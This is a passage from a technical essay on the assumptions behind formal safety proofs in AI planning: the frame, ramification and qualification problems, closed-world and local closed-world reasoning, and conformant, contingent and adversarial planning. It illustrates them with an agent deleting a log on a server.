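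A modeller who does think of links can still get the constraint wrong. If the constraint has no direction, it only excludes states in which `link` and `copied` are true and `log` is false. A server that refuses to delete any file with a link pointing to it would also satisfy the constraint, and its data would be safe. McIlraith calls a constraint that blocks actions a qualification constraint. In the power plant, the pump and the manual filling must never be on together, so the agent cannot turn on one while the other is running. McIlraith (1997) offers some rules of thumb for telling the two kinds of constraint apart, but concedes in *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* that she has no provably correct method for doing it automatically, so somebody has to know what the system does.

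### Qualifications and the full disk

The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions for an action to succeed. McCarthy's best-known example is a car that won't start because there is a potato in the tailpipe. He also describes a boat that will take people across a river, provided it has oars, doesn't leak, and so on. A sensible modeller wouldn't think to rule out the potato in advance, and adding that precondition would still leave others out.

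Some qualifications follow from known constraints. McIlraith uses a method of Lin and Reiter's to compile these into precondition axioms. Under the resulting axiom for the power plant, the agent can turn on the pump if and only if the manual filling is off. The "if" half is a completeness assumption about preconditions, because it implies that nothing else ever stops the agent from turning on the pump. A jammed switch would make it false.

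The server model has a gap of this kind because `copy` requires only `log`, not free disk space. When the disk is full, as in the earlier example, the command writes an empty file and reports success, so the agent continues with the plan. The table compares the model's states with the real ones for both faults.

| After | Model | Server that makes links | Server with a full disk |
|---|---|---|---|
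| start | {log} | {log} | {log} |
| `copy` | {log, copied} | {log, copied} | {log} |
| `request_key` | {log, copied, key} | {log, copied, key} | {log, key} |
| `delete` | {copied, key} | {key} | {key} |

A precondition that is too loose normally cannot invalidate a claim of unreachability, and the full disk alone doesn't. A `copy` that creates no backup leaves the server in {log}, a safe state that the model already contains. If the server really required a backup for `delete`, the last step would fail. The data is lost because a different check takes the place of that requirement. The agent may check only its own record of what it has done, or a wrapper may look for a file with the right name and find the empty one. Either way, `delete` is possible on the server in a state where the model forbids it, so the model's precondition is stricter than the world's, and that kind of error does invalidate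 a safety proof.

Adding free disk space to the preconditions of `copy` covers only one cause of a bad copy. The agent may also have exceeded its storage quota, or the log may be partly unreadable, and each new case needs its own fluent. Comparing the backup with the log before deleting anything is better, because it detects a bad copy whatever the cause. But if the backup is a link to the log, the comparison always succeeds, because reading the link returns the contents of the log itself.

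Schubert handles almost all of Sandewall's test stories by plain deduction, but for one version of the potato story he suggests probabilities instead. Probabilities fit the problem because when we turn the key, we think a blocked tailpipe is possible but very unlikely. A reachability proof can't represent "very unlikely", so the modeller must either leave the case out or allow it everywhere.

The three problems are easy to confuse because each concerns something missing from an action's description. McIlraith distinguishes them as the problems of representing what stays the same, identifying implicit effects, and identifying when an action is possible.

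| Problem | Test | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | If an action's description doesn't mention a fluent, can one still derive the fluent's value afterwards? | Is `copied` still true after `request_key`? |
| Ramification | The action had its listed effects. Did they bring about any other change? | Deleting the log also destroyed the linked backup. |
| Qualification | The listed preconditions were true. Did the listed effects occur? | Copying onto a full disk produced no backup. |

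Any STRIPS model passes the first test, which concerns only the model. The other two require checking the server. A model can therefore specify a definite value for every fluent after every action and still have the wrong value for an important one.

### Whether the frame problem is solved

Logicians mostly regard the frame problem as settled. Shanahan writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the technical frame problem is "more-or-less solved". Researchers now have several concise ways to describe what an action leaves unchanged, and he considers them adequate for logic-based AI research even when actions overlap, have uncertain outcomes or cause indirect effects.

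The agreement took time and was never complete. A year after the Yale shooting paper, McDermott (1987) reached mostly negative conclusions about the larger project of writing common sense down in logic, which he had enthusiastically promoted. Shanahan's book *Solving the Frame Problem* ends with an epilogue called "Is the Frame Problem Solved?". A contributor to ETAI's *Reasoning about Actions and Change*, an online discussion among researchers, complained of "the miserable state of research in nonmonotonic reasoning and action".

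Philosophers have used the name "frame problem" for something broader. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them when it acts so that they stay roughly true. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider. When the robot in the earlier example moves the tea-cup, it has to change its belief about where the cup is, but not its beliefs about the teapot or the room temperature. If there was a spoon in the cup, it has to change its belief about the spoon too. A robot with a vast store of beliefs can't re-examine all of them after every movement.

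Programs usually deal with this by updating only the facts that an action is known to change, as STRIPS does. This takes little computation, and Schubert showed that it is logically sound when suitable closure axioms are true. But it doesn't help the robot find out that the spoon matters. Fodor compares this difficulty to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

Which consequences of an action are relevant depends on the robot's task, so telling it to consider only the relevant ones is not enough. Removing a cup from a cupboard matters for making tea because the cup can now be filled, but for cleaning the cupboard because it exposes the shelf underneath. Rules for relevance would therefore need rules for recognising the context, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that those would need a wider context, and so on without end. Fodor saw a more basic problem, because anything the robot knows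 might bear on the consequences of an action, so no limit fixed in advance is safe.

McDermott answered that people also miss consequences of their actions, as beginners at chess often do, so a robot that stops thinking too early is no worse than we are. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain when to stop thinking. Shanahan seems to agree with Fodor. He notes that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, so a process can have access to everything and still be fast. The remaining puzzle is how the process would work out that it should look up bananas and mandolins.

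Fodor also attacked the law of inertia. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Shanahan responds that logic can describe the change in fridgeons quite concisely, so this is no obstacle to the technical solution. But he accepts the metaphysical point that inertia is a reasonable default only for a suitable choice of fluents, and it is hard to say what makes a choice suitable.

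Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' questions "merely superficially related" to the original problem. Shanahan's main reply on behalf of AI is that researchers who only want to build better programs, and make no claims about human-level intelligence, can ignore the objections of Fodor and Dreyfus.

That seems right for the power plant, where engineers know the parts and can go through the connections one by one. It is less convincing for a safety proof about a server that many people use and alter. The logicians have shown how to state concisely that nothing else changes, but their method needs a correct list of what does change, and the philosophers are asking where such a list could come from. A modeller could work on the server for years without a reason to include whether a backup is a link, because it makes no difference to reading the log, copying it or requesting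 a key.

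## The closed-world assumption: facts and objects left out

A modeller can list every precondition and effect correctly and still describe the server's initial state incorrectly. Every proof starts from that description, and STRIPS treats any fluent missing from it as false.

### Facts, objects and names

Reiter (1977) defined the closed-world assumption for databases in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under this assumption, if the database does not imply a positive statement, such as "Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse", the statement is assumed false. Under the open-world assumption, its truth is unknown.

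The closed-world assumption avoids the need to list negative facts, which usually far outnumber positive ones. One of Reiter's examples has four teachers, three students, and a table listing the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. If someone asks who does not teach student B, the closed-world assumption gives the two teachers whom the table doesn't pair with B. Without the assumption, nothing follows about who doesn't teach B until someone also enters the eight negative facts.

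Reiter points out that this convention presumes total knowledge. If nobody knows whether a certain teacher teaches student C, the table cannot leave the question open. The convention also fails with either-or knowledge. Suppose an administrator knows that one of two logs, A and B, is under a legal hold, which forbids anyone to destroy it, but doesn't know which. The facts imply neither that A is under a hold nor that B is, so the closed-world assumption makes both false, which contradicts what the administrator knows. Reiter proved that this kind of contradiction never arises in a consistent database of Horn clauses. It doesn't arise in a STRIPS state either, but only because a STRIPS state cannot express the either-or fact.

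In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981), Reiter sets two further assumptions beside this one. Domain closure means that the objects named in the database are all the objects there are. With names c₁, …, cₖ, this is the formula

∀x (x = c₁ ∨ … ∨ x = cₖ).

The unique name assumption means that different names stand for different objects, so cᵢ ≠ cⱼ whenever i ≠ j. The table compares the three assumptions with the frame assumption.

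| Assumption | On the server | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Closed world | a fact not listed at the start is false at the start | the log is under a hold that nobody recorded |
| Domain closure | the named files are the only files | the folder contains a second old log |
| Unique names | two file names mean two files | one disk appears under two directory names, so the "backup" is the log itself |
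| Frame | an action changes only what its description mentions | requesting a key also empties the backup folder |

Under the frame assumption, if there was no hold before `copy`, there is none after it. The assumption doesn't determine whether there was a hold at the start, and it carries any mistake in the initial state into every later state.

The closed-world assumption is easy to confuse with domain closure, the assumption that every object has a name. Reiter's closed-world rule adds negative facts only about named objects. It makes "B is a log" false for every name B not listed as a log, but it cannot rule out an unnamed log, because there is no such sentence about an object without a name. Concluding from log(A) and copied(A) that every log has a backup therefore also requires domain closure, which is built into PDDL, as Soutchanski (2026) notes in *Automated Planning with Incomplete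 Open World Models*.

Under a stronger form of the closed-world assumption, each fact is true of the listed objects and of nothing else that exists. Soutchanski cites a result by Röger, Helmert and Nebel that dropping domain closure then makes no difference to planning, because all the unnamed objects are alike. But if the initial facts are incomplete about even one property of objects, planning becomes much harder.

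### The legal hold and the second log

Suppose a court case requires the company to keep the original log, not just a backup. Let `hold` be the fact that the log is under a legal hold. No action places or lifts a hold, so `hold` is a fixed fact, but for convenience we list it in the states along with the fluents. The new forbidden condition is that `hold` is true and `log` is false.

Nobody has recorded a hold, so the initial state is still {log}. No reachable state then contains a hold, so the forbidden condition is unreachable, and a certificate with the formula ¬hold passes every test. Then someone finds a letter from the company's lawyers, and the initial state becomes {log, hold}. From there, the usual plan `copy`, `request_key`, `delete` ends in {copied, key, hold}, which is forbidden. The action descriptions have not changed and every step of the old proof was valid, but the proof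 no longer applies because this one observation changed the initial state.

Other proofs remain valid despite the letter. `log ∨ copied` is an invariant as long as `log` is true at the start, whether or not there is a hold or the agent already has a key or an older backup. Repeating the test of the initial state with every unlisted fact left unknown shows whether a proof depends on the closed-world assumption. The proof that the data survives passes because `log` alone implies `log ∨ copied`, but the proof about the hold fails because `log` does not imply `¬hold`.

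A modeller can also choose whether a missing record permits or blocks an action. Instead of a fact `hold` that blocks deletion, the model can use a fact `released`, meaning that the legal department has released the log, as a precondition of `delete`. If nobody has recorded a release, the closed-world assumption makes `released` false and the log stays. "`log` or `released`" is then an invariant, and proving it doesn't require assuming that any fact is false in the initial state. The real server must still check for the release, and the release must be genuine.

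Suppose another program has left a second, old log in the same folder. The real `delete` command removes every file in the folder whose name ends in `.log`, while `copy` backs up only the log that the modeller knew about. The plan ends in {copied, key}, which is safe in the model, but on the server the second log is gone and has no backup. In the simulation argument's terms, this bad situation matches no forbidden state.

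Discovering the second log does not contradict the proof, because no statement in the model is about that file. The lawyers' letter changed one entry in the initial state, but to include the second log, someone has to add a name for it and new fluents and actions.

Off and Zhang illustrate both gaps in *Open-Ended Domain Model for Continual Forward Search HTN Planning* with a robot looking for a red mug. The robot knows only that Bob's mug is in the kitchen. Bob's mug may be red, or there may be a red mug the robot has not seen. A closed-world reasoner determines only that it cannot derive a red mug. It gets the same result for Bob's mug being in the office, even though that is impossible because a mug can be in only one room at a time.

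Off and Zhang address this by letting the planner work out which missing facts would allow it to continue. If the robot has to take the mug to the kitchen but doesn't know whether the door is open, the planner stops with a partial plan and asks about the door. In the server example, it would ask about a release if `delete` required one, but not about a hold that no precondition mentions.

### Planning for every possible initial state

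Conformant planning replaces the initial state with a set B₀ of possible initial states. A conformant plan is a single sequence of actions that works from every state in B₀ without any sensing. An action a is applicable to a set B if it is applicable in every state in B, and applying it produces the set {γ(s, a) : s ∈ B}. The goal must hold in every state of the final set.

Suppose nobody knows whether the log already has a backup, so B₀ contains {log} and {log, copied}. Copying the log leads from either state to {log, copied}, so the rest of the usual plan works and the agent never has to find out which state it started in.

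Acting does not reveal whether there is a hold. If B₀ contains {log} and {log, hold}, any plan that deletes the log enters the forbidden condition from the second state, so no acceptable conformant plan exists. That answer is correct, but it is unhelpful if there is no hold. Kiesel, Burns and colleagues, in *Open World Planning for Robots via Hindsight Optimization*, consider conformant planning too restrictive for most robotics because it makes many problems unsolvable. It can also require a lot of computation, because the planner searches among sets of states, and four facts allow 16 states but 65,536 sets.

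Contingent planning adds sensing actions and lets the plan branch on their results. Suppose `check_hold` looks up the log in the legal department's register. This changes nothing on the server, but afterwards the agent knows whether the state is {log} or {log, hold}. In the first case the agent follows the usual plan, and in the second it leaves the log alone. Such a plan is safe for every result the planner allowed for.

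Planning for every outcome takes longer because the plan can branch on the result of each check. Twenty independent yes-or-no checks can have over a million combinations of results, although a planner that can treat the logs separately avoids most of them. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, find the exponential increase in planning time daunting, but they think planning for every outcome is appropriate in critical domains with irreversible actions. Deleting a log that a court has asked for is a clear example, so the extra planning time seems justified for a handful of facts.

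Both methods still assume that the true initial state is in B₀. According to Soutchanski, the earlier conformant planners also require domain closure, so the second log would be missing from every state in B₀.

When the initial state is incomplete, the absence of a conformant plan for the forbidden condition does not prove that the condition is unreachable. No single sequence of actions leads from both {log} and {log, hold} to a state with a hold and no log, because a hold is never reachable from {log}. A conformant planner would therefore correctly report that no plan exists, even though three actions lead from {log, hold} to the forbidden condition.

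| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The plan works | one plan reaches the goal from every state in B₀ |
| No conformant plan reaches the forbidden condition | every plan misses it from at least one state in B₀ |
| The forbidden condition is unreachable | every plan misses it from every state in B₀ |

Proving the last claim requires either a search from each possible initial state or an inductive set that contains them all. With an invariant, this can take little extra computation, because only the certificate's first test changes, so that every state in B₀ must satisfy the formula.

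### Local closed worlds

An agent often has complete information about one small part of the world. The UNIX command `ls -a` lists every file in a folder, so an agent that has just run it knows that any file not listed isn't in the folder. Golden and colleagues built the planner XII around such local closed-world statements. XII controlled a "softbot", a software robot that carried out tasks by running UNIX commands.

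XII keeps one database of facts that it knows to be true or false, and a second database of statements of the form LCW(Φ). Here Φ is a pattern with variables, and LCW(Φ) means that every instance of Φ that is true in the world is in the first database. After `ls -a` on the folder `/old`, for example, XII stores the names of the files it found and the statement LCW(in(f, /old)). To decide whether a fact is true, it

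1. looks for the fact in the first database and, if it is there, returns the stored value,
2. otherwise checks whether the second database implies local closure for the fact and, if so, returns "false",
3. otherwise returns "unknown".

This gives the second log a name if that log is in the folder. The softbot cannot determine whether either log is under a hold until it consults a source that covers all holds.

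XII can also handle goals such as "back up every log in `/old`". If a single command covers all the files, XII can use it without knowing their names. Otherwise, it lists the folder to obtain local closure, then plans a backup for each file it found.

Actions can create local closure or destroy it. Suppose the softbot knows all the files in a folder and the length of each one.

| What happens | Result |
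|---|---|
| The softbot deletes all the files | it knows the folder's contents, even if it had never listed them |
| It compresses one file | the new length is unknown, so it no longer knows all the lengths |
| It moves in a file of unknown length | it no longer knows all the lengths, unless it measures the new file |
| It moves a file out | it still knows the lengths of all the files that remain |

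Golden and colleagues call the second case information loss and the third domain growth. XII checks for both while it plans. If a step would destroy closure that a later step needs, XII can move the first step elsewhere in the plan or add an observation that restores the closure. A companion paper, *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (1994), presents the underlying method for updating these statements.

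Golden and colleagues tested the softbot on file searches and relocations, with and without reasoning about local closure.

| Problems | Local closure | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | yes | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| | no | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all solvable | yes | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | no | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

The softbot finished every problem with local closure, but without it hit the 100-second limit on eight problems in the first set and one in the second. The difference is largest in the set with unsolvable problems, where a softbot that cannot tell when it has looked everywhere keeps running commands in case one reveals something. In one typical search without local closure, it ran 16 redundant `ls` commands.

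A later article by Etzioni and colleagues, *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (1997), reported that an inference took about two milliseconds and that the method cut the number of actions their Internet softbot executed about a hundredfold. The method is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes returns "unknown" when the answer is "false", though it made over 99% of the inferences they wanted. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, by Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, later presented a method that is also complete and still tractable.

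These figures show that the softbot wasted less effort, but they don't measure how often a file it counted as absent was really there.

### Objects that appear and disappear

Listing a folder works when the unknown objects are all in one place and the set of objects doesn't change. In other problems, nobody can list the objects in advance because the plan creates and destroys them.

*Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) presents PSIPLAN, a representation for domains where the set of objects is unknown or infinite. It lets a planner update its knowledge after an action in polynomial time, without enumerating possible worlds. Goals can cover all objects with stated exceptions, such as every old log except those under a hold. A version extended with sensing ran in Writer's Aid, a program that found and downloaded references for people writing academic papers.

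Soutchanski goes further and allows actions to create and destroy objects. One example has any number of pizza trays and any number of people who want equal slices. Cutting a slice that runs from 0 to 100 degrees destroys it and creates two new ones, from 0 to 50 and from 50 to 100. If tray T1 is known to hold the large slice, cutting that slice and serving the halves to Bob and Sue achieves the goal, however many other trays and people exist. If nothing is known about any slice, no plan is certain to work.

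This version of planning, called bounded proper planning, drops both the closed-world assumption and domain closure. The initial description is a finite list of facts known to be true and facts known to be false, and everything else is unknown. If T is the set of known true facts and N the set of known false ones, an action whose lists do not overlap changes them to

T′ = (T \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),  N′ = (N \ Add(a)) ∪ Del(a).

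This applies the STRIPS rule twice. When `hold` is unknown at the start on the server, it is still unknown after `copy`, `request_key` and `delete`.

A description like this fits infinitely many worlds, some with infinitely many objects, so the search needs other limits to stay finite:

- The plan has at most N actions, and each can create only finitely many objects.
- Preconditions ask for facts known to be true, along with simple comparisons, and only finitely many objects can meet them at any point.
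- Objects about which nothing is known are interchangeable, so a few of them can stand for all the rest. By a theorem of Hector Levesque's, a question with m quantifiers needs only m such representatives.

Within these limits, Soutchanski's planner is sound and complete. Any plan it finds works in every world that fits the description, and if such a plan of at most N steps exists, it finds one. It assumes deterministic actions and does no sensing.

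Soutchanski tested the planner on puzzles based on the television show *Countdown*, in which it adds or multiplies the numbers on counters to reach a target. At least six counters hold numbers, but the total number of counters is left open. The planner ran on ten addition and ten multiplication problems, with N = 100, using A* and greedy search, which always follows the most promising estimate. A* solved all twenty. Greedy search ran out of memory on one addition problem, and on four others it examined over 9,000 situations while A* examined five. Both methods took between 9 and 40 seconds on the multiplication problems.

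Soutchanski describes this as a proof of concept. The tests did little to exercise open-world reasoning, because the initially known counters were always enough to reach the target. The bound on plan length is also a weakness for a safety claim. As with SAT-based search up to k steps, failing to find a plan does not rule out longer ones. Here, it also does not rule out plans that work in only some of the possible worlds.

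The logic underneath can do something that a list of named files cannot, which is to support proofs about files without names. Let log(x, w) mean that file x is an old log present in situation w, and let the successor state axiom be

log(x, do(a, w)) ↔ log(x, w) ∧ a ≠ delete(x).

If delete(x) requires a backup of x, and no action destroys backups, then every log that was there at the start is either still there or has a backup. The proof is the same as for the single log, with a variable in place of the log's name, so it covers the second log even if no one knows that log exists. But it depends on the axiom that deleting one file leaves the others alone. The command that removes everything ending in `.log` violates that axiom. The model is missing an effect of the command, and no treatment of unknown objects fixes that.

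### Sampling possible worlds

A rescue robot entering a collapsed building doesn't know the floor plan or how many people are inside. Kiesel and colleagues estimate that even a simplified grid of 100 locations allows about 10⁵² layouts, each with around 10¹³ ways to place ten victims. A planner therefore can't prepare a branch for every combination of layout and victim locations.

One shortcut is to plan as if the missing objects existed. Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues built a rescue robot that does this (*Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*). According to Kiesel and colleagues, its planner assumes that there are victims to find, so that the robot will explore, and replans when new information arrives.

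Kiesel and colleagues instead sample many possible worlds, a method known as hindsight optimization. Before each action, the robot

1. generates a number of complete worlds that fit what it knows so far,
2. tries each applicable action in each of these worlds, and uses an ordinary closed-world planner to find the cheapest way to continue,
3. averages the costs for each action and carries out the one with the lowest total,
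4. observes the result and starts again.

This approximation is optimistic. The true value of a position is min E[cost], the lowest expected cost of any single plan. The method instead calculates E[min cost], the average of the lowest costs in the sampled worlds. This average is never higher than the true value, because the planner can choose a different plan for each world, as though the true world were already known. Kiesel and colleagues add preconditions that require the robot to sense a hypothetical fact before using it, so that it doesn't act on facts it hasn't observed.

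In one test, the agent had to make an omelette from eggs that might be bad. With 256 samples per decision, planning took an average of 12.9 seconds for three eggs and 76.7 seconds for four. Levesque's earlier method, which computed a complete plan in advance, took 1.4 seconds for three eggs and 1,681 seconds for four. Sampling was therefore slower for three eggs but scaled much better.

In simulated buildings, a simple hand-written exploration routine found slightly more victims than sampling did when the victims were spread evenly. Sampling did better when the victims were concentrated in one part of the building and the robot's expectations reflected this. On a physical robot with three simulated victims and a ten-minute limit, sampling found at least one victim in all ten runs. It found all three in either two or three runs; the article gives different numbers in its text and table.

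The method provides no guarantee about any single world. Kiesel and colleagues say its main vulnerability is to unlikely worlds that matter a lot. Suppose one log in a thousand is under a hold, and the agent incurs a penalty of 1 for checking the register and 100,000 for destroying a log under a hold. Deleting without checking has an expected penalty of 100, so the agent should check. But the chance that none of 256 sampled worlds contains a hold is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77%. In that case, deletion has no penalty in any sampled world, and the agent deletes the log. Making the release a precondition of `delete` would prevent this by requiring the agent to sense the release first.

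### The evidence for a closure statement

A local closure statement is also an assumption, though a much smaller one. XII records LCW(in(f, /old)) after running `ls -a` because whoever described the command wrote that it lists every file in the folder. That is true of `ls -a`, but the statement doesn't cover a log in a subfolder or on another disk. If someone writes LCW(hold(f)) as an effect of reading the legal register, and one hold exists only in an email, XII will treat that hold as false, just as a planner that assumed a closed world throughout would.

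Even so, the smaller assumption is an improvement, because someone in the legal department can confirm or deny that every hold is in the register. Nobody could do that for the assumption that every fact not on the list is false.

Closure statements can also go out of date. Golden and colleagues assume that the softbot's information is correct and that no hidden changes invalidate it, so the world has to change more slowly than the softbot plans and acts. In practice, they relaxed this assumption by giving facts and closure statements expiry times. De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning*, show that an agent with incomplete knowledge can still use closed-world reasoning if it receives sensing information at the right moments. For the second log, the right moment is just before the deletion, because last week's listing is weak evidence of what is now in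 a folder that other programs write to.

All these methods can represent ignorance only about facts the modeller has named. Conformant and contingent planners consider different combinations of values for the listed fluents. Kiesel and colleagues' robot can consider only the kinds of building its generator produces. Soutchanski's planner allows for infinitely many unknown objects, but their properties all come from a fixed vocabulary. If that vocabulary consists of `log`, `copied` and `key`, a server has the same state in the model whether or not it is under a legal hold. The modeller cannot mark the hold as unknown, and no sensing action will check for it, because the model has no fluent for it.

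## Actions and outside events left out

A model with the right fluents, a correct initial state and accurate action descriptions can still be wrong about what can happen. The agent may be able to do something the modeller did not list, or another program may change the server while the agent works.

An unlisted action breaks action closure, and a change made by another program is an exogenous event. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives natural processes and other agents' actions as typical sources of exogenous events.

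### A command missing from the model

Suppose the agent works through a shell, which accepts far more than the three listed commands. One of the others, `overwrite`, replaces the contents of a file. It requires `log` and deletes `log`, because replacing the contents destroys the old log. A single `overwrite` takes the state from {log} to { }, and the data is lost.

The plan `copy`, `request_key`, `delete` still works because it doesn't use `overwrite`. Adding an action to a model leaves every old plan applicable, with the same result, so the reachable set can only grow. A newly discovered action can therefore disprove a claim that a state is unreachable, but not a claim that a state is reachable. Here, the agent can use `overwrite` to remove the log from any of the four states that contain it, which makes all eight states reachable. Enforcing the preconditions of `delete` would not prevent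 this, because the agent can remove the data without running `delete`.

A certificate makes it easy to check a new action. Only the third test concerns actions, so the checker just has to check whether the new action leads out of the inductive set. A command that only reads the log passes, while `overwrite` fails because it leads from {log} to { }.

But a shell accepts an unlimited number of commands, so the modeller can't test each one and can instead check what the agent's account has permission to change. If the account can write to the log, the modeller can add one action that removes `log` to represent every command that might do so, and the proof then fails. Suppose instead that the account can only read the log and add new files to the backup folder, and that a separate service deletes logs after checking for a backup. Action closure is then a claim about file permissions, which an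 administrator can inspect.

### A job that deletes old backups

Suppose action closure holds, but the server runs the nightly clean-up job mentioned earlier, here called `expire`. The sequence `request_key`, `copy`, `delete`, `expire` ends in the forbidden state {key}, but the outcome depends on when the job runs.

| When the job runs | Effect on the plan | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| before `copy` | none, because there is no backup yet | {copied, key} |
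| between `copy` and `delete` | the server refuses the deletion | {log, key} |
| after `delete` | none, because the plan has finished | {key} |

The plan fails in the second case, but the data is safe. In the third, the plan achieves its goal but the data is lost, perhaps after the agent has shut down.

Adding `expire` to the list of actions is enough for an unreachability proof, but it doesn't work for finding plans. If the goal were to free space on the backup disk, the planner would return the plan `expire`, which the agent can't carry out. A model used for planning therefore has to separate the agent's actions from outside events.

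### Strong and strong cyclic plans

One way to do this is to let an action have several possible outcomes. The transition function T(s, a) then gives the set of states that may follow when the agent performs a in s. If the job may run just after a deletion,

T({log, copied, key}, delete) = {{copied, key}, {key}}.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* points out that the combined result of an action and an event can depend on their order. If the job runs just before the deletion instead, the server rejects the deletion and nothing is lost. A modeller who allows only that order will miss the loss in any plan that ends with `delete`.

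When an action can have several outcomes, a plan has to specify what to do in each state that may arise, so it becomes a policy. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three guarantees. A weak plan might reach the goal, while a strong plan is certain to. A strong cyclic plan may repeat steps, but it can always still finish, and the goal holds whenever it does.

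If there were no job but `copy` sometimes failed without changing anything, there would be no strong plan for deleting the log, because every attempt to copy it might fail. There would still be a strong cyclic plan, which is to repeat `copy` until there is a backup, then request the key and delete the log.

A planner can find such plans by working backwards from the goal, as *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) describes. Let X be the set of states already covered, starting with the goal states. The strong preimage of X contains each state-action pair (s, a) whose outcomes are all in X, written T(s, a) ⊆ X. The weak preimage contains each pair with at least one outcome in X.

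On the server, the first strong preimage adds {log, copied, key}, where the agent can delete the log. The second adds {log, copied}, where the agent can request the key. The search for a strong plan then stops without covering {log}, because `copy` may leave the server in {log}. The search for a strong cyclic plan continues with a weak preimage, which adds {log} with the action `copy`.

Strong cyclic plans depend on a fairness assumption. In the version that *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) uses, if the agent performs an action infinitely often in the same state, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. Copying to a full disk violates this assumption because every attempt fails for the same reason, and the agent could retry forever.

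The log would still be safe in that case. Although fairness matters for proving that something eventually happens, it doesn't affect proofs that a forbidden state is never reached. A policy that can reach such a state can do so in finitely many steps, and fairness excludes no finite sequence of outcomes.

Even a strong plan guarantees nothing about what happens after it reaches the goal. If the goal is to have a backup and no log, the plan ends in {copied, key}, but the job can still delete the backup the next night. Keeping the data safe requires a policy that avoids the forbidden states indefinitely.

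### The environment as an opponent

We can find such a policy by treating the environment as an opponent in a game. The agent acts or waits, and then the opponent decides whether the job runs. According to *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System* (2011), the planner UMOP extended strong and strong cyclic planning to such opponents by combining symbolic search with game playing.

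To find the states from which the agent can stay safe, start with the set X of all states that are not forbidden. Then repeatedly replace it with

{s ∈ X : T(s, a) ⊆ X for some action a},

counting waiting as an action, until nothing changes. On the server, X starts with six states. The first round removes {copied} and {copied, key}, because the job can destroy the only remaining copy whatever the agent does. The other four states all contain `log`, and the agent can safely wait in any of them. A safe policy therefore exists, but it never deletes the log. The agent's task and the safety requirement are incompatible as long as the job can remove any backup.

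*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* describes how to turn this question into a strong cyclic planning problem. The method adds an artificial goal that every action taken in a safe state may reach by chance, and it makes the forbidden states dead ends, from which the goal can't be reached. A strong cyclic plan must keep the goal reachable from every state it can enter, so it never enters a forbidden state.

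The agent needs a way to stop the job from deleting the backup. Suppose the agent can mark a backup as protected, the job skips protected backups, and `delete` requires a protected backup. The agent can then copy the log, protect the backup, request the key and delete the log. If the job removes the backup before the agent protects it, the agent makes another. An opponent could remove every backup before the agent protects it, so the agent might never finish, but the data would survive. A real job would do the same if it ran whenever a new backup appeared.

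Timing can also make a plan safe. *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* (2013) describes CIRCA, a planner in which some changes happen only after a delay. When such a change would lead to failure, CIRCA schedules an action to pre-empt it. For example, if the job removed only backups older than 30 days, the agent could renew the backup every week, though the data would be safe only as long as the agent kept running.

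### Assumptions about the environment

In reactive synthesis, a program builds a controller that must satisfy a specification S whatever the environment does. If no such controller exists, engineers can add an assumption E about the environment and ask for a controller that satisfies E → S. On the server, E might be that the job never removes a protected backup.

This makes the assumption explicit, but if E is false, E → S is true whatever happens to the data. The controller may even make E false itself. For example, if E is the assumption that the backup disk never fills up, a controller that fills the disk with copies and then loses the log still satisfies E → S. Assumptions that the controller cannot influence are therefore safer.

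| Method | What a proof establishes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Weak plan | the agent may reach the goal | the favourable outcomes can really occur |
| Strong plan | the agent reaches the goal | the list of outcomes is complete |
| Strong cyclic plan | the agent eventually reaches the goal | the list is complete and the outcomes are fair |
| Safe policy | an agent that follows the policy never enters a forbidden state | the list of outcomes is complete |
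| Controller with an assumption | S holds | the assumption E |
| Events added as actions | no sequence of steps reaches a forbidden state | the lists of actions and events are complete |

The planner in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) ignores alternative outcomes when it plans towards the goal, because they are too sporadic for anyone to estimate their probabilities accurately, but it takes them into account for safety. The developers add only "foreseeable alternative outcomes", so the safety guarantee does not cover an event they failed to foresee.

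When people can estimate the probabilities of outside events, they can look for a plan that is likely to succeed, as *Planning with External Events* (2013) does. But a small risk adds up if it continues after the plan ends. A job with a 1% chance of removing the backup each night has about a 97% chance of removing it within a year.

### Allowing any event at any time

A modeller who distrusts every list of events could let outside events change any fluent at any time. Every state would then be reachable in one step, and the modeller could prove only contradictory conditions unreachable.

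A more useful model lets outsiders change some fluents arbitrarily but not others. If they can change only `key`, the proof that the data is safe still works, because the formula `log ∨ copied` doesn't contain `key`. If they can remove the log or its backup, the proof fails. In general, a proof based on an inductive formula remains valid whatever outsiders do to fluents that aren't in the formula. This is a reason to keep the formula short. Adding "`log` or `key`" to it would make the proof depend on nobody else removing the key, even though the data's safety doesn't depend on the key.

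The modeller can then ask the administrator who else can remove the log or the backup. If the backups are on storage that doesn't allow deletion, the modeller has a specific reason to rule out the backup's removal. If nobody can say what else writes to the disk, the worst-case assumption is right, even though it means the agent must leave the log alone. A proof that relies on a false assumption is worse than no proof, because it may persuade someone to allow the deletion.

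### Closed environments that were open

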